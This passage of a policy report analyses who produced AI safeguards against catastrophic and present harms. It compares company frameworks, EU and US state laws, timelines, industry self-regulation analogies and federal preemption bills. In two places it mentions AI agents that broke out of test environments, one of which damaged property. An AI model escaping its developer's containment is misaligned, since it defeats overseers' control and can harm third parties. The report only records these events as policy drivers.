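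Present harms get more attention than catastrophic risks overall, but only because of the attention to privacy. More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, and slightly more include detailed measures against dangerous capabilities, so federal officials and legislators have evidently not ignored catastrophic risks.

### Proposals and enacted laws

Hung and colleagues count failed bills alongside laws and do not separate the two by topic, so their count for each risk can include safeguards that were never enacted. Across the whole archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 43% of the documents it classed as "hard law" had been enacted, while 46% were defunct and the rest were still proposals. These percentages may differ by topic, since some kinds of bill pass more easily than others.

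The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers only enacted measures, of which there were 147 from January 2020 to March 2025. Most were provisions of the annual defence acts. They typically commissioned studies, called for assessments or supported research, and very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems. Some dealt with catastrophic risk, for instance by requiring a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks. But Congress imposed few duties on developers about either kind of harm in this period. The Take It Down Act, which imposed duties on online platforms, came two months later.

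According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, its staff divide each defence act in the archive into separate documents, so one statute can be counted many times. This may inflate the figures for national security topics, including dangerous capabilities.

The archive generally excludes laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights and negligence law, so it omits many of the rules that already prohibit discrimination by employers, as well as the consumer and nuisance laws that California is using against OpenAI. It includes state and company documents only ad hoc. State law is a large omission. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported in April that, since its previous newsletter, 13 states had enacted or substantially updated AI laws, on subjects including companion chatbots, deepfakes and health insurance. The missing laws mostly concern present harm, so the federal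 counts probably understate how much public bodies have done about it.

### What companies acknowledge

There is no equivalent map of company safeguards. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the closest study, examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The researchers used a language model to find statements about the same 24 risks, and people reviewed every classification.

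Thirteen of the 100 largest companies developed general-purpose AI. Eleven of these acknowledged discrimination as a risk of AI, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. If acknowledging a risk counted as producing a safeguard, these counts would reverse the developer half of the split.

However, a company can acknowledge discrimination without doing anything about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported taking some action against AI risks, but they rarely linked an action to a particular risk. The researchers had planned to make that link themselves but found too little detail. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the researchers drew it up in December 2025.

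The study may also have missed some catastrophic-risk safeguards. It found that only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities, but Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA had all published safety frameworks about such capabilities by then. The researchers must have missed at least one framework or classified its contents under another risk, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

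*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares public and company measures directly. It scores 21 prominent laws, policies and declarations from 0 to 3 on how well they deal with 29 risks. A score of 2 means a text has some provisions against a risk, and a 3 means it also has a way to enforce them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. On security and conflict, the policy scored 2.3 and the Act 0.5. But no company document scored a 3 on any risk, and the few 3s went almost entirely to the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms. One person assigned these scores, and the Act's may be low partly because it leaves the details to a separate code. Still, the scores suggest that developers' texts are stronger on what to do about catastrophic risks, while public texts are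 stronger on enforcement.

### The cases by role

The table classifies 20 measures by who started them, wrote them, made them binding, carries them out and enforces them. The first ten mainly concern catastrophe, and the other ten mainly concern present harm.

| Measure | Initiator | Author of the content | Binding force | Implementer | Enforcer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks, from 2023 | METR and Anthropic | Each company, using METR's idea | The company itself | The company | The company | Fits the split |
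| White House commitments, 2023 | White House | White House and companies | None | Companies | Nobody | Partial exception: government asked first |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean governments | METR, companies and officials | None | Companies | Nobody | Partial exception: governments organised it |
| AI Act's systemic-risk tier, 2024 | Parliament and Spanish presidency | Officials and legislators | EU law | Developers | AI Office | Clear exception |
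| EU Code's safety chapter, 2025 | EU legislators | Independent experts, drawing on company frameworks | EU law, indirectly | Developers that sign | AI Office | Exception with mixed authorship |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Senator Wiener and advocacy groups | Legislators and academics; developers for their frameworks | State law | Developers | Attorney General | Exception, but partly codification |
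| New York's RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Two state legislators | Legislators and governor; developers for their frameworks | State law | Developers | Attorney General and DIGIT | Exception, but partly codification |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | State legislators | Legislators; developers for their frameworks | State law | Developers and auditors | The state | Exception, strongest on audits |
| Chip export controls, from 2022 | US government | Officials | Federal law | Chip sellers and data centres | Commerce Department | Clear exception, if it counts as a safeguard |
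| California's suit against OpenAI, 2026 | Attorney General | Earlier legislators; OpenAI for its assurances | State law | OpenAI, if it loses | Attorney General and courts | Exception on enforcement only, so far |
| New York City's Local Law 144, 2021 | City council | Council and city agency | City law | Employers and auditors | City agency | Fits the split |
| Model cards and bias software, 2018 | Google and IBM researchers | The same researchers | None | Developers | Nobody | Clear exception |
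| Facial-analysis corrections, 2018 | Outside researchers | Companies | None | Companies | Nobody | Mostly fits: critics prompted it |
| Image provenance standard, 2022 | Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others | Their coalition | None | Software makers and platforms | Nobody | Clear exception |
| Training against self-harm advice, 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | None | OpenAI | Nobody | Clear exception |
| Election deepfake accord, 2024 | Companies | Companies | None | Companies | Nobody | Partial exception: followed state laws |
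| Safety by Design pledge, 2024 | Thorn and All Tech Is Human | Thorn, with companies | None for the pledge itself | Companies | Nobody | Partial exception: non-profits led |
| Chatbot protections for teenagers, 2024–26 | Mostly families, officials and the press | Companies | None at first | Companies | Nobody at first | Mostly fits: outsiders forced the pace |
| California's chatbot laws, 2025–26 | Legislators and campaigners | The same groups, with some influence from OpenAI | State law | Chatbot companies and auditors | Injured users and the state | Fits the split |
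| UK Crime and Policing Act, 2026 | British government | Government and Parliament | National law | Authorised testers | Police and courts | Fits the split |

### How the unit changes the count

Here, a measure counts as "voluntary" if companies can choose whether to be bound by it, and as "legal" otherwise. These labels roughly indicate who produced each measure, and they favour developers by crediting them with the Seoul commitments. The AI Act's systemic-risk tier and the Code count as one legal measure because the Act's fines back both. California's suit does not count because no court has ruled on it.

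That leaves three voluntary measures against catastrophe and five legal ones. The voluntary share depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Voluntary | Legal | Voluntary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures, with all company frameworks as one | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Measures, with 12 company frameworks counted separately | 14 | 5 | 74% |
| Companies bound, added up across measures | 48 | 20 to 60 | 44% to 71% |
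| Measures with penalties | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The 48 consists of 12 companies with frameworks, 16 that signed the White House commitments and 20 that signed the Seoul ones. The Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies. If each of the three state laws covers about as many, the total for the legal measures is 20 to 60. The state laws' compute threshold is higher than the EU's, so the total is probably towards the lower end. This row excludes chip controls because they mainly bind companies that sell or host chips. The leading developers appear many times in both columns.

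The penalty count is the most lopsided, but two of the five laws, New York's and Illinois's, do not take effect until January 2027.

Seven of the ten present-harm measures in the table of cases are voluntary, but most of them were included because they looked like exceptions to the split, so they are not a fair sample. If each of the 13 states in Orrick's update passed just one present-harm law, adding those laws would reduce the voluntary share from 70% to 30% (7 of 23). A full list of company measures might raise it again.

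### What this means for the readings

Other groups produced at least one catastrophic-risk safeguard, the AI Act's systemic-risk tier, and developers produced at least one present-harm safeguard, model cards, so the division between them is not absolute.

It is also not generally true that developers wrote the content of catastrophic-risk safeguards while public bodies and civil society wrote the rest. Developers did not write the chip controls, the AI Act's systemic-risk tier or Illinois's audit requirement, but they did write model cards and most of the early protections for teenagers.

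A narrower version holds up better for catastrophic risk. In seven of the first ten rows, including all three state laws and both EU measures, developers largely decide what level of risk should stop a model's release. Officials set the limits only in the chip controls, and those limits apply to hardware. The other two measures, the White House commitments and California's suit, have set no such limit.

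If the pattern means that developers produced most catastrophic-risk safeguards and other groups produced most present-harm ones, the data cannot confirm or refute it. Public bodies have clearly passed many laws against present harm, but nobody has counted the measures companies took against it. The voluntary share of catastrophic-risk safeguards ranges from none to about three-quarters, depending on the unit counted. A complete archive of company measures, sorted by harm, would supply the missing count but would not settle which unit to use.

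## Was the split a temporary phase?

Developers published the first company safety frameworks in 2023, and within three years the EU, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the same dangers. That sequence suggests that the split was only an early stage in dealing with a new kind of risk. Other explanations fit parts of the record too, and each predicts something different:

- **A phase.** Companies see a new danger first and can act without a vote, and legislators later turn their practices into law. Public bodies should then take over more of the work each year, and present harms should have gone through the same sequence earlier.
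- **A lasting division of labour.** Developers have technical knowledge and access to models that officials lack. Laws may multiply, but companies should keep choosing the tests and the limits on risk.
- **A reversible shift.** Who produces safeguards depends on who holds office and what worries voters. Governments should then delay, weaken or repeal rules when politics changes, and pass new ones after a scandal.

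### Who moved first

The table gives the earliest clear example of each step for catastrophe and for three present harms. Enforcement includes action under older laws that do not mention AI.

| Harm | Company measure | Government-brokered pledge | AI-specific law | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | September 2023: Anthropic's policy | July 2023: White House commitments | August 2024: EU AI Act takes effect | November 2026: California sues OpenAI |
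| Bias | September 2018: IBM's bias software | July 2023: White House commitments, on bias research | November 2021: New York City's hiring law | March 2019: US housing department charges Facebook over ad targeting |
| Election deepfakes | January 2020: Facebook bans deceptive deepfakes | July 2023: White House commitments, on marking AI-made content | June 2019: Texas | September 2024: US communications regulator fines the organiser of the Biden robocall |
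| Chatbots and young users | March 2023: OpenAI reports testing GPT-4 for self-harm advice | None known before the law | May 2025: New York State's law on AI companions | February 2023: Italy's privacy regulator blocks the companion app Replika |

Counted by calendar month, Anthropic's policy came 11 months before the AI Act took effect and 23 months before the Act's duties on systemic risk began to apply. California sued OpenAI 38 months after the policy. IBM released its bias software 38 months before New York City's bias law. For chatbots, the gap between company action and law was 26 months. Texas legislated on deepfakes seven months before Facebook's ban.

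These dates do not support the first-mover reading, which says that developers acted first against catastrophe and public bodies acted first against present harm. Only deepfakes clearly fit it. Companies acted on bias well before legislators did. On chatbots, regulators and companies acted at almost the same time. Italy's regulator acted against Replika, citing risks to children, a month before OpenAI described its tests.

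The reading fits the evidence on catastrophic risk little better. The White House commitments came two months before Anthropic's policy, and the first chip export controls, if they count, came 11 months before it. Developers clearly acted first only in comparison with legislation, and even that lead shrinks to one month if executive orders count as law. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, required developers to report on their largest models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

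Companies also went through a period of publishing principles about present harms. Microsoft and Google both published AI principles in 2018, with promises about fairness and accountability. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, found 84 such documents, including 19 from companies and 18 from government agencies. Principles about catastrophe are just as old. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Companies took longer to turn principles about catastrophe into procedures, and Anthropic's policy came exactly five years after IBM's bias software.

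Part of the split may therefore exist because bias safeguards are older than catastrophic-risk safeguards. In 2023, New York City was starting to enforce its hiring law while developers were still writing their first catastrophic-risk frameworks. This supports the idea that the split was a temporary phase, but the timing does not fit it well. If catastrophic-risk rules had followed the same timetable as bias rules, the first law would have arrived in November 2026. It arrived more than two years sooner because the EU was already negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared and did not wait for company practice to mature.

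Enforcement and legislation also came in a different order. Officials used existing housing law against bias and privacy law against companion apps before legislators passed AI laws on either. They had few opportunities to use older laws against catastrophic risk until AI agents broke out of tests and damaged someone's property.

### What pledges led to in other industries

The best-studied comparison is with the chemical industry. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other subjects, but the early programme had no outside audits or explicit penalties.

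King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

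The difference may exist because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Noam Kolt's doubts about AI developers rest on the same point.

Less reassuringly, research suggests that pledges can hold back legislation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Learning about a modest voluntary programme made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, especially if every company in the industry had joined. Companies seem to understand this. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that toxic emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and took this as a sign that companies were trying to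 head off regulation.

Chemical security shows how a pledge can be followed by delay and then a weak law. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Jon Corzine proposed a law requiring chemical plants to reduce their hazards. The American Chemistry Council opposed it and added a security code to Responsible Care in 2002. Congress legislated in October 2006, five years after Corzine introduced his bill. The law let each plant write its own security plan, allowed officials to accept industry programmes, and barred them from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure. In July 2023, Congress let the scheme lapse.

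SB 53 works in a similar way but is weaker in one respect, because chemical plants had to meet federal performance standards and California sets none for AI frameworks. But company pledges on AI have not caused a comparable delay. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The pledges mainly gave legislators a milder model to copy.

The US government had been licensing nuclear reactors for two decades when operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute still inspects and rates plants alongside the federal regulator. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, argues that it worked partly because it could rely on the regulator's power. So a lasting division of labour need not mean weak oversight, though in this case a public body set the minimum standard.

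### How a promise can become a legal duty

A voluntary practice can gain legal force without a new statute. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen through negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

American courts often consider an industry's customs when deciding what was reasonable, but they do not have to accept them. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boat had no working radio to receive weather warnings, even though most tugboats had none. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo.

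The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose outside testing would cost a developer $2 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1.5% to 1%. The tests would reduce expected losses by $5 million (0.005 × $1 billion), more than they cost, so a court could find the developer negligent for skipping them even if no competitor ran them.

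A published framework makes such a claim easier to bring because it shows that at least one company considered the precaution practical, which weakens a competitor's excuse for not taking it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards from public bodies, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, could have a similar effect. A company that breaks its own policy also gives the plaintiff useful evidence, though American courts do not usually treat internal rules as the legal standard.

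However, negligence law is a poor substitute for regulation of catastrophic risk. Someone normally has to suffer harm before suing, and then has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused it. The damage could also exceed everything the company owns. Congress faced that problem with nuclear power in 1957 and capped the industry's liability at the insurance available. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap did not limit the danger itself. The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025.

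The legal risk may also discourage new promises. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert published after the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that any commitments matched what they were telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Companies that follow this advice will publish fewer specific promises, so legislators and courts will have less company practice to build on.

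### The rules that governments delayed

Two of the best-known older rules on present harm have been weakened. If law simply replaced company practice over time, these older rules should be the most secure.

An amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring and education. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the EU published it on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

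Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*). The delays are 16 and 12 months, respectively. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one official reason was to make sure companies had the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply.

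The duties on systemic risk took effect in August 2025 without formal standards, because developers could use the Code of Practice instead. The first high-risk rules will apply 28 months later. According to Orrick, the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The EU has therefore moved faster against catastrophic risk than against discrimination, which is the opposite of what the split predicts for a public body.

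It did not retreat on all present harms, though. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the bans start on 2 December 2026, 11 months after the Grok scandal.

Colorado went further and replaced its law before anyone had to follow it. Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Legislators could not agree on changes in 2025, and a special session that August only delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Akin, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025).

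The developer xAI then sued to challenge the law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that it violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. In May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, with support from both parties (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

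The new law requires companies to disclose details such as a system's intended uses and the categories of data behind it. Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that it drops the original law's duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. The new law is due to start in January 2027, 32 months after Polis signed the first version, but enforcement may be delayed further. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI does not have to file that request until the state has finished writing its rules.

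Colorado legislators first wrote duties to prevent harm and ended up with duties to disclose, as happened with the catastrophic-risk bills in California and New York. Similar pressure from business can weaken either kind of safeguard.

### The campaign against state laws

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate almost unanimously rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Congress also declined to include a similar provision in the annual defence bill (McGuireWoods Consulting, *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*, 2026). Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties had opposed that provision (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

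President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 (the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied mainly on lawsuits and pressure. The attorney general set up a task force in January to challenge state laws in court (the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)), and the Commerce Department was supposed to list "onerous" ones by 11 March. The order named only Colorado's law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

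The law firm ZwillGen expected bias testing and impact assessments to be among the order's main targets, and noted that the order left child-safety laws out of its plans to override state laws. "Present harm" is too broad a category to explain the politics, because protecting children from chatbots has support in both parties, while rules against algorithmic discrimination have become part of a partisan dispute over diversity policies.

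States largely ignored the warning. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI.

The bills of 2026 tried to trade state laws for a national one:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Override state AI laws without creating a new regulator | Not enacted |
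| Great American AI Act, June | Override some state laws for three years and regulate frontier models | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Require published frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers | Introduced in the House, not enacted |
| Senate negotiators' bill, September | Create a duty to design against catastrophe and let the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation |
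| Anthropic's draft, October | Let the government block a model only if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic is revising it |

Events seem to have helped the House bills. According to LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support the June draft. When she and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, a co-sponsor mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

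The sponsors had also narrowed the override of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June version did too little about advanced AI. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors reworked the draft over seven weeks, and the new bill won the endorsement of Public Knowledge, a campaign group that had opposed the draft. The FRONTIER Act would make audits national policy, so replacing state laws with it could increase public control. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as waiting in a House committee.

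The Senate plan could go further by letting the federal government block the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators, including the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Their draft would also override state laws.

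Anthropic's draft shows how a developer can help write a law that binds it. In June, the company had urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). Its draft would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. Registered evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment, but developers could pay them (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

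Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the bill after safety advocates protested.

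The November 2026 elections may change what Congress will accept. WilmerHale describes large Democratic gains at the federal and state levels and expects more congressional oversight and enforcement of AI companies in 2027.

### Which explanation fits best

For catastrophic risk, the evidence moderately favours the view that the split was temporary, at least in who makes safeguards binding and who enforces them. In 2023, developers' frameworks had no legal backing. By late 2026, the EU could fine developers, three states had passed laws, and California had gone to court. Even the Republican-led Senate negotiations include a power to block models.

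The evidence supports only moderate confidence because the record covers just three years and the cases are not independent. New York copied California, and the EU's Code drew on company frameworks. The reversal of the federal reporting order and the diffusion rule also shows that one election can undo public measures on catastrophic risk.

Politics explains the rules on present harms better than a simple progression from company practice to law does. Colorado rolled back its rules on discrimination and the EU postponed its own, while both Europe and America advanced rules on sexual images and young chatbot users. That progression cannot explain why governments treated these harms so differently at the same time.

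The idea of a lasting division of labour also still holds in part. All of the laws still let most developers decide how much risk is too much, and Anthropic's draft would still let the government act only in an emergency.

Several outcomes by the end of 2028 would count against the hypothesis that the split was a temporary phase. The strongest evidence against it would be a federal law that overrides state laws without requiring audits or something equally demanding. The hypothesis would also look wrong if no public body had used a catastrophic-risk law to fine a developer or force it to change its practices, or if Illinois had repealed or postponed the audits due to begin in 2028.

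The other explanations can be tested over the same period. The division of labour will no longer look permanent if California or Congress sets its own limits on acceptable risk and applies them to a model. The recent reversals will look more like delays if the EU's high-risk rules start on their new dates and Colorado's law survives in court despite federal opposition.
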